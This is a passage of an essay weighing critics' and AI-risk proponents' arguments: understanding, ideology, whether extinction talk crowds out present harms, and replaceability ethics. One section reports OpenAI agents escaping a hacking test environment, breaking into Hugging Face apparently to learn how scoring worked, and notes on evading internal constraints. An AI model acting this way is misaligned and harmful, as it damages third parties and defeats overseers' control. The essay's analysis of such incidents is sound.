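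Häggström concedes that nobody has proved this mathematically. The theory describes what a machine would do if it pursued a goal consistently. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained language model pursues any goal that consistently.

### Text without understanding

Bender's best-known objection, which is behind the parrot comparison, is that a language model has only the forms of words (their spelling or sound), not their meanings. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she explains both this and why people overlook it. Fluent speakers, she says, encounter form and meaning together so reliably that they forget the difference.

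On this account, more data only gives a better model of the forms. Asked in *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025) about the hope that AI will solve climate change, Bender mocked the belief that with enough text and computing "the racist pile of linear algebra combusts into consciousness". She added that "smarter" isn't a sensible scale.

This argument works best against (1b). Bender could accept that a machine might one day outthink people and still deny that chatbot companies are on the way to building one.

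The central disagreement is over whether a system has to understand anything to be dangerous. In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, everyone dies. In a footnote, they invited sceptical readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands" throughout. Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, rejected this substitution in *AGI*, an episode of the podcast they present together (Bender and Hanna, 2025). Bender said the two are very different, because it matters whether people believe a text or recognise that a machine produced it. Hanna said she did not want to debate people whose every assumption was "absolutely batshit", and Bender said she and Hanna would ridicule them instead.

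Bender is right that believing a chatbot understands can harm readers, since someone who thinks it understands her symptoms may follow advice she would otherwise check. But many harms don't depend on what a reader believes. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what a king is, and a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever it understands. Häggström's premises are about capabilities and goals, not understanding. Bender's argument answers them only if a lack of understanding would stop a system from doing dangerous things, which is a testable prediction.

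By 2026 some results counted against this argument. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a test that university researchers published that May. It contains 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, and a model passes a task if it turns a reported flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 passed 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 passed 54 (6%). The other combinations of model and software passed fewer than 15 each. Most attempts failed, but the successes are hard to attribute to readers' imaginations because each required a working attack.

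Mathematics is more disputed. In Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, an OpenAI employee credits current AI with "frontier math breakthroughs". The episode notes for Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, link to experts' accusations of research misconduct over OpenAI's results and to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's statement that the company was trying to take credit for his work. If the accusations are right, the company behaved badly and the results are less original than it claimed, but they could still be correct. A system that can recombine other people's work into a correct new result is more capable than the phrase "stochastic parrot" leads most people to expect.

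The older objection that a program which only writes text can't seize control of anything physical has held up less well. In 2024 Häggström answered that such a program could persuade humans to act for it. Companies have since connected models to software tools, so a model can run a program or change a file without having to persuade anyone.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack, with its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran the model as a large number of agents, which got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The escape began on 9 July and the attack on 11 July, according to Reuters, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On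 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the model was its own.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Willison and other early commentators wrote that the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked.

This incident is hard to reconcile with the view that systems without understanding can only mislead. The agents carried out a long series of steps against a real company's defences, and this did not depend on anyone at Hugging Face believing that a person had written a text. The incident also gives some support to premise (2), because software that OpenAI had trained to reach objectives tried to reach one in a way OpenAI would have forbidden.

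The incident supports the rest of the case for advanced-AI risk much less. OpenAI had removed the safeguards and set a hacking task, so the agents were doing roughly what the company had asked, but somewhere it hadn't asked them to. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, let alone the ability to overpower humanity. Bender can also maintain that the model understood nothing, but she would then have to accept that understanding matters less to safety than she has suggested.

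Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes how observers quickly split over an AI incident. One camp saw the birth of a machine civilisation, in which hundreds of agents found one another, built institutions and sacrificed themselves for the group. The other saw an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test.

### Who gets the blame

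The second camp's reading fits the harm critics' argument about responsibility. In the 2023 statement, they wrote that language that makes software sound like a person "misattributes agency", and that its builders should be held accountable. Bender gave KQED everyday examples of wording that leaves out the company. People say that AI is thirsty when a company is using water to cool its machines, or that AI needs a lot of data when a company is collecting it.

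Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applied this to the intrusion. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls it a story about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the intrusion. She thinks the tale of rogue machines is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look extremely powerful. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that other experts also blamed human error, faulting OpenAI for testing in an environment that it hadn't fully isolated.

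The argument had worked well a few months earlier against Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose posts led Elon Musk to announce the "very early stages of singularity". Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) pointed out in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* that an agent could post there only after a person had given it access. The bots appeared to be founding a religion, but a model trained on the internet can write about a new religion, or a plot against humanity, without anything else happening, whereas events at Hugging Face went beyond writing.

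Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied to readers who had told him there was nothing to worry about because software has no intent. He agreed that attributing values to models can excuse the people who build them. But he argued that a company can be responsible for its models' behaviour and still not fully control it, and that the intrusion showed both. A court can likewise hold a dog's owner liable for a bite without deciding what the dog was thinking, partly because everyone knows that dogs act without instructions.

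Some writers object to the vocabulary but still take the danger seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait, but also reports researchers' growing concern and their calls to slow down.

Khlaaf and many safety researchers therefore disagree less about who is to blame than about what would fix the problem. If basic precautions would have been enough, regulators can require them and punish companies that skip them. Safety researchers fear that more capable systems will get past precautions that are good by today's standards. July's events don't show whether this will happen, because OpenAI's precautions were poor. By early September, Techdirt had counted three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. Reuters' sources also described notes found in OpenAI's infrastructure that explained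 how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. These reports could mean that the companies are careless, that the systems are getting harder to contain, or both.

### The argument from ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued against the movement's ideas in their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, related movements that expect technology to transform humanity or the cosmos, or that supplied the reasoning and money for such hopes. The article's subtitle links the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

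The 2023 statement had already made part of this argument. Its signatories described the Future of Life Institute as sympathetic to a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were also appalled that a footnote to the pause letter listed eugenics, which has had real victims, as only "potentially catastrophic".

Their main target was longtermism, the view that our effects on the very long future matter enormously when we decide what to do now. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. That would outweigh almost any harm a company does to its workers today. The critics are alarmed that someone who reasoned this way could feel justified in neglecting the labellers in Nairobi.

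But people can worry about AI without counting those future people. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of AI killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is sound, but he is no longer keen to use it in public. He would rather say that we and the people we love could die within years.

He accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology". His most specific charge is that they quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling machines that outsmart us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but cut the end of his sentence. Hinton had added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", and without those words he seems not to care about them.

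More fundamentally, a belief's origins don't make it false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but the method is sound, and researchers now use it to study bias in language models. Even if everyone who fears advanced AI had discreditable reasons for it, premises (1a), (1b) and (2) would be just as likely to be true.

Häggström also tries to explain why some critics dismiss the risk. He suggests that AI ethicists have opened so many talks with a joke about the Terminator films that they have come to believe AI safety is silly, and that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble with a danger that would kill both groups. He labels this as speculation and offers it only after arguing that the risk is real, but explaining why someone might hold a view doesn't show that the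 view is wrong.

An idea's origins can still be a reason to be careful about who acts on it. Torres argues that the people who fear advanced AI and the people racing to build it have common roots, so those who now want to slow down will rejoin the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström finds the grouping strange but admits that it explains some things. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction and then kept racing. Until about 2022, he says, talk of slowing AI down was nearly taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. A government choosing advisers on AI would be right to ask what kind of future those advisers hope for and how much harm to living people they would accept to get there.

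Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. It applies something like Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to a machine that is supposed to do everything. Safety researchers have good reason to take this argument seriously, because it makes a promise of "safe AGI" harder to believe.

### Warnings as advertising

In late 2023 the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked a room of AI experts for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* (2025) with this scene and argue that the number is fantasy presented as statistics. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves people in awe of the technology and makes its builders look powerful, "if not godlike". The spread of answers does suggest that the experts weren't measuring anything. But a probability that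 nobody can measure is unknown, and Bender and Hanna write as though it were zero.

Bender and Hanna also argue that "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect paradise, hold nearly the same position. Bender told KQED that both groups believe AI is real, coming soon and unstoppable, and that they differ only about the outcome. Religion News Service quotes their book as saying that nearly all doomers think AI development is good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign warnings about AI are sincere, but think others are running a con.

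This describes the heads of AI companies quite well. It fits badly with people who want to stop AI development, because they don't think it's unstoppable. Hanna's own example was also weak. She told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company, and Bender had read out his description of himself as a "former OpenAI researcher" on their podcast. People can also agree about how powerful something is and seriously disagree about the rest, just as two engineers can agree that a dam holds back an enormous amount of water but disagree about whether its cracks endanger the town below.

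A company's interest in a claim affects how much its word is worth. The usual way to work this out is

odds after hearing a warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't).

Suppose you put the danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A company that likes to seem powerful might issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises your estimate only to about 14%. A well-informed employee might resign over the danger 20% of the time if it's real and 2% of the time if it isn't. The resignation is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises your estimate from 10% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, and a sincere employee can be wrong, which would make a resignation weaker evidence. But they illustrate why a chief executive's p(doom) deserves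 little weight, and why that's no reason to ignore everybody else who is worried. Häggström's premises don't depend on anyone's word, so self-interest is no reason to discount them.

The intrusion into Hugging Face makes poor advertising for OpenAI. Some of the Platformer columnist's readers insisted that it was a marketing stunt. He replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, hacked a partner and failed to notice for several days, and that law enforcement had become involved. A more careful version, close to what Khlaaf argued, is that OpenAI could benefit from the disaster by presenting it as proof of its models' power. The columnist thought this argument was slightly better but doubted that the publicity was worth the damage. A company that wants to look powerful would surely rather warn about a future model than admit it couldn't contain its current one.

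### The calls to slow down

Some of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 risked much more than others. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They risked fairly little by signing, since they kept their jobs and weren't asking for an immediate pause. In September, Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned after warning that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

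Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should slow down when its safeguards can't keep up. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when models couldn't work coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks, but he now considered the situation "totally different". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

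Sceptics in business suspected a motive other than publicity. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS in *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. She argued that a slowdown would let the big companies save billions on training and sell what they already have before they go public, and that it could also bring in rules that hurt cheaper rivals. This objection is better than the one about advertising because it is specific about what the companies would gain. It is a good reason not to let them write the rules for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the risks they warn about aren't real.

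Bender and Hanna haven't changed their minds. In May, before the intrusion, they described Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the "existential threat" of AI as the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism", in the notes to *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). In the notes to an August episode of their podcast, they put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and accused parts of the press of helping Altman promote his claim that the Singularity had already arrived. In November, after the US elections, they complained that leading Democrats were deepening their ties with "AI safety" "grifters". Whittaker's remark about a ghost story and Gebru and Torres's article both predate these events, so neither is a response to them.

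The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September that people who distrusted the AI companies had long distrusted safety researchers too, seeing them as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe. She thought the left had now largely dropped the idea that AI risk was "a fake marketing tactic", and gave Sanders much of the credit. This is one observer's impression of a few hectic weeks. If she's right, Bender and Hanna now disagree about AI risk with some of the people who share their views on labour, copied work and the power of the companies.

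## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

A critic could accept that advanced AI might one day be dangerous and still want people to talk about it less, because the talk takes attention that present harms need. This crowding-out claim was very common in 2023. That year the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeated the complaint, saying that extinction talk diverts policy attention and funding.

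Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms depends partly on whose attention is meant. A voter can become more worried about both at once, but a Senate subcommittee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on labellers' wages. Grant money and newspaper space are also limited, though less strictly. Testing the claim also requires estimating how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. If funding for research on bias rises by 10% in a year of extinction headlines but would have risen by 30% without them, the headlines have reduced that funding even though it grew.

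### A fixed pool and a growing one

In Häggström's simple model of the dispute, AI safety and AI ethics both belong to a larger field, which covers everything people do to understand AI's effects on society and steer them. If this larger field has a fixed amount of attention and money, any that AI safety gains is lost to AI ethics. But interest in AI safety may also persuade people that the larger field matters more than they had thought, and some of the new money may go to AI ethics.

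Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on C, with $6 million for ethics and $4 million for safety. Its board reads about extinction and moves $2 million to safety, which leaves ethics with $4 million. That is the fixed pool. Now suppose the same reading convinces the board that AI in general deserves more, so it doubles the budget to $20 million and gives ethics 40%. Ethics now gets $8 million. Its share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but it has $2 million more than before. With those shares, ethics comes out ahead whenever the total grows by a factor of more than

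60% / 40% = 1.5.

Changes in ethics' share of spending or in its budget are therefore poor evidence of whether extinction talk helped or hurt it. If the board would have doubled its spending anyway because of ChatGPT, and kept ethics at 60%, ethics would have received $12 million. Extinction talk would then have cost ethics $4 million, even though its budget rose that year.

Häggström says that theory can't settle which case is the real one, and he doesn't claim that the existing studies do either.

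### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence is about ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

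Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance (0.05 × 69 = 3.45), so they also corrected their results for the number of tests.

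| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

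People who read headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. Their ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The −0.42 result supports the critics most. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter a little less, perhaps because discrimination seemed minor by comparison. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But that experiment included no Britons, so the effect may have been real in Britain.

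Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but anyone dividing a fixed budget has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The other experiment that Häggström cites is much smaller. For *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, a four-week course project in 2023, Daniel Friedrich surveyed students, some of whom answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias, while the rest answered them in the opposite order. His summary, *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, gives the sample as 82. Thinking about safety first didn't lower concern about bias, measured by perceived importance, support for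 policy or support for research funding. It raised support for policies against bias (β = 0.23), which was the only significant effect. Testing three measures in two directions makes six tests, and the probability of at least one false positive in six independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The positive effect therefore needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

### Before and after the open letters

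Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked at real events rather than survey answers to see whether talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harms. The pause letter and the company heads' warning about extinction brought the subject into the news in spring 2023. Häggström reports that Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of that year.

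His evidence included web searches, Twitter followers, grants and government policy. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two, raising its annual funding from about $330,000 to $550,000. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' claim better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

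ChatGPT and GPT-4 complicate the comparison because they had made people interested in everything to do with AI. Foundations may also have begun work on their 2023 grants before the letters appeared. Grunewald tried to account for general interest in AI when he analysed the searches, and most of the effects he estimated were too small to distinguish from zero. Greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly more interest in Emily Bender and slightly less in copyright, but he acknowledged that his model left out other likely causes.

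Some critics claim that talk of extinction helps companies by attracting money, which then drowns out discussion of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the investment then made people more afraid.

### Lawmakers' time

By 2026 American lawmakers had taken up both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI, usually in separate bills. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two state laws from late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The New York law names loss of control as one of these risks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists 43 bills about labelling AI-generated content, which critics of language-model harms had called for. Seven had become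 law, including one in California. California's legislature had therefore acted on both kinds of harm, though the number of laws is little guide to their strength.

State advisory committees have paid more attention to present harms than to catastrophic risks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Eleven discussed discrimination or toxic content. Only two or three discussed cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, a risk that appeared in 48% of the research papers used for comparison.

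In Congress, attention has shifted toward catastrophic risk. Under a draft bill from June 2026 and the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that July, licensed organisations would inspect the most advanced models. Both are aimed at catastrophic risk, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In Britain, a House of Lords committee accepted the critics' argument outright. It didn't rule out catastrophe, but it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

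### Research and company priorities

The critics' numerical evidence looks strongest for research. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and shifted the focus away from harms that people suffer now.

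But the total number of papers accepted at these conferences nearly tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. The number at the two ethics conferences that met in both years, FAccT and AIES, grew slightly faster, from 138 to 444. The rise of safety research doesn't seem to have reduced the number of papers at these two conferences, though it might have grown faster without that rise. Paper counts are also only a rough guide to who received grants.

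*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly studied alignment and pre-release testing, while academics came to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion or false information.

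Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company that studies how its product harms customers may produce evidence that regulators and plaintiffs can use against it. They also count RLHF as alignment research, so some of the growth they found may be the product development that Jessica Dai described, which would have covered its costs even if nobody had mentioned extinction. However, published papers don't show budgets, and none of these studies counted newspaper articles, so the claim about press space remains largely untested.

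### Who gets invited, and what they propose

The critics have a better argument, which holds even if the public cares just as much about present harms. The way officials describe a problem affects whom they consult and which solutions they consider. If they describe it as a machine escaping control, the obvious experts are the people who build such machines, and the obvious remedies are tests and emergency plans. An inspector working under the FRONTIER AI Act would check twice a year whether a developer was reducing catastrophic risks. The inspector would have no reason, in that job, to ask what the labellers earned or whose books the developer used to train the model.

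*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar argument, that influential policy agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review points out that Hoes and Gilardi did not rule this out, because they measured individual opinions.

Silva finds such a gap in AI companies' published safety plans. Most of these plans require extra safeguards when a model crosses a threshold for dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking or loss of control. Few have a threshold for discrimination, so a model could treat Black job applicants worse without triggering any safeguards. NVIDIA's plan is an exception, since it refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee.

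Silva also found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The number is low partly because the models had to put each paper in one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics, even if its authors called it safety.

The best evidence on who gets invited to testify comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which studies six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry, counting Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Leach lists under both industry and academia. No witness was a data labeller or spoke for a union. But one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, testified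 at the last of the six.

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must build it before its rivals do. Fear of extinction isn't among them. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified at the second hearing, but they didn't get the pause they had asked for. The hearing's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

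The state committees' reports ignored the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, but industry still dominated. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. The 18 reports also neglected some of the harm critics' main concerns. Only 16% mentioned concentrated power, compared with 41% of the research papers, and 16% mentioned damage to the environment, compared with 38%. Critics are right that these subjects and the people who study them are often missing, but the promise of economic benefits seems enough to push them aside even without talk of extinction.

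Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but in 2025 he said he had been wrong. He thought the argument was wrong about political coalitions as well as individual opinion, and pointed out that since Biden's executive order on AI, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts while refusing to work together.

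### Whether present harms crowd out advanced-AI risk

Safety researchers seldom make the opposite complaint, that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction. When Häggström looked for it, he found little beyond occasional snide remarks. He reports that the safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to AI ethicists' work, only to the demand that safety researchers keep quiet. Talk of present harms could still draw attention away without prompting complaints. The state committees gave advanced-AI risk very little space, and only 11% of their reports mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, but they may have thought the risk unlikely or a matter for the federal government.

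There is little experimental evidence. In Friedrich's survey, students who thought about bias first were no less concerned about safety, but a sample of 82 could easily miss a small drop. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis covered only the effect of extinction talk on attention to present harms.

Attention to present harms could even help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does may make other threats to humanity worse. If so, repairing that damage is partly work on preventing extinction. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The think tank hopes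 that people mobilised by everyday concerns will demand broader safeguards, but the resulting safeguards may be narrower. An age limit on chatbots, for example, would not keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

Some policies force a choice between the two concerns. One reader of Friedrich's summary objected that many people worried about extinction had wanted only a few companies to build the most advanced AI, to limit the race to develop it. That would concentrate power in the companies the harm critics want to weaken. Friedrich answered that competition law and taxes could limit the damage. A government would then have to restrict who may build advanced AI and also restrain the companies it allows to build it.

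## The argument that someone else will do the work

A researcher may agree that her name would lend an AI company credibility and that her work would help it sell chatbots, but still doubt that refusing the job would achieve anything. On this argument, the company will train its next model anyway. If she refuses, it will probably hire someone who worries less about slurs, false answers or labellers' wages, and the model may be worse as a result.

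Whether that is right depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you refused. Philosophers were already debating replaceability in weapons research in the 1970s.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the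 work harder.

A utilitarian judges an act by how much well-being results from it, and so thinks George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes a little more slowly. Williams doubted this was the right answer. He thought utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

Two years later, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover (1975), defended the view that only consequences matter, but he didn't think it easily excused the weapons scientist. The excuse that someone else would do the work would also cover a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Few people would accept it from them, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their results would find it hard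 to refute, so he answered it by counting the results more carefully.

Glover first addressed a different excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit takes a noticeable amount from any one villager, but all the villagers lose their lunch again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch, as in the first week.

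An engineer who is one of several hundred people training a chatbot therefore can't excuse herself by saying that her contribution is tiny. But this doesn't answer the older chemist's argument, because someone else will take the job if George refuses it, whereas every villager keeps one more bean if a bandit stays at home.

### A formula for the choice

The comparison between joining and refusing fits in one line. Let V be the harm you would prevent by taking a job and L the harm you would do through the credibility and speed you add. V′ and L′ are the same quantities for your replacement, and q is the chance that the company fills the post anyway. Then

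net value of joining = (V − qV′) − (L − qL′).

Suppose V = 10, V′ = 7 and q = 0.9. You would prevent 10 units of harm, but an average of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 units would have been prevented without you, so you prevent an extra 3.7. Now suppose L = 5 and L′ = 2, because your replacement is less well known and less skilled. You add 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2 units of harm, so joining reduces harm by 0.5 overall. If L is 6, joining increases harm by 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are guesses too, and nobody can estimate how much a reputation helps a company precisely enough to settle a case this close.

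The same formula can be rearranged as

(V − L) − q(V′ − L′).

In the first example, your replacement would do 7 − 2 = 5 units of net good, so the more likely the company is to find such a person, the less reason you have to join. Joining is worth 5 if nobody else would take the post, 0.5 if q is 0.9, and nothing if q is 1. A likely replacement is a reason to take a job only if that person would do more harm than good, though people usually mention the replacement as a reason to take it.

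Suppose George's research would do 4 units of harm, his rival's would do 7, and neither would prevent any. If q is the probability that the rival gets the job when George declines it, the value of George taking the job is 7q − 4, which is positive when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. The older chemist told George that his rival was certain to get the job if George declined, which would make q 1 and the value 3.

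A harm critic who believes that RLHF does more harm than good, whoever works on it, is in George's position. She might estimate V = 4 and L = 6 for herself, and V′ = 1 and L′ = 6 for her replacement. She would do harm by joining, but less than the person who would otherwise have the job, so joining is the better choice whenever q is above 0.4. The replaceability argument is therefore harder to dismiss for a critic with a very negative view of RLHF than for one who thinks it mildly useful.

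Both versions leave out what you would do instead. Glover pointed out that a scientist who declines weapons work can look for a more useful project, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Let A be the good you would do elsewhere, and A′ the good your replacement would do elsewhere if you took the post. We then have to subtract a further A − qA′ from the value of joining. With A = 2 and A′ = 1, that is 1.1, which turns the +0.5 in the first example into −0.6. George has no other offers, so his A is close to zero. A linguist or sociologist with a university post might do a great deal of good by studying covert bias for a regulator, so her A could be the largest number in the sum.

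### The neutrality objection

Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse the harm in a job has to apply it to the good as well, because if others would do nearly the same work, joining does little of either. An engineer might say that her company's sales would have grown just as fast without her. If her replacement would have done as much harm, then L = L′ = 5, and with q at 0.9 she adds only 0.5 units of harm. But if her replacement would also have prevented as much harm, then V = V′ = 10, and she prevents only 1 extra unit. Her net contribution is then 0.5, rather than the 9.5 she would get by claiming credit for all 10 units prevented.

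Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly on the grounds that others would have developed it anyway. One reader objected that if so, his work was roughly neutral, and otherwise it was harmful because it had made AI more capable.

Christiano rejected both halves of the argument. If nobody else would have built RLHF, its harms still have to be weighed against its benefits, and the total could be positive. In the formula, setting q to zero leaves V − L. If others would have built it later, he said, it still matters when and how it was done. He thought most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly by making things happen sooner. By the reader's reasoning, a company that built ever larger language models would also have no effect on the arrival of AGI if somebody else would have built them eventually.

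He was right that being replaceable in the long run doesn't make work neutral. But an earlier date brings forward the harm together with the good. If RLHF arrives T years early and does v units of good and l units of harm in each of those years, the difference is

T × (v − l).

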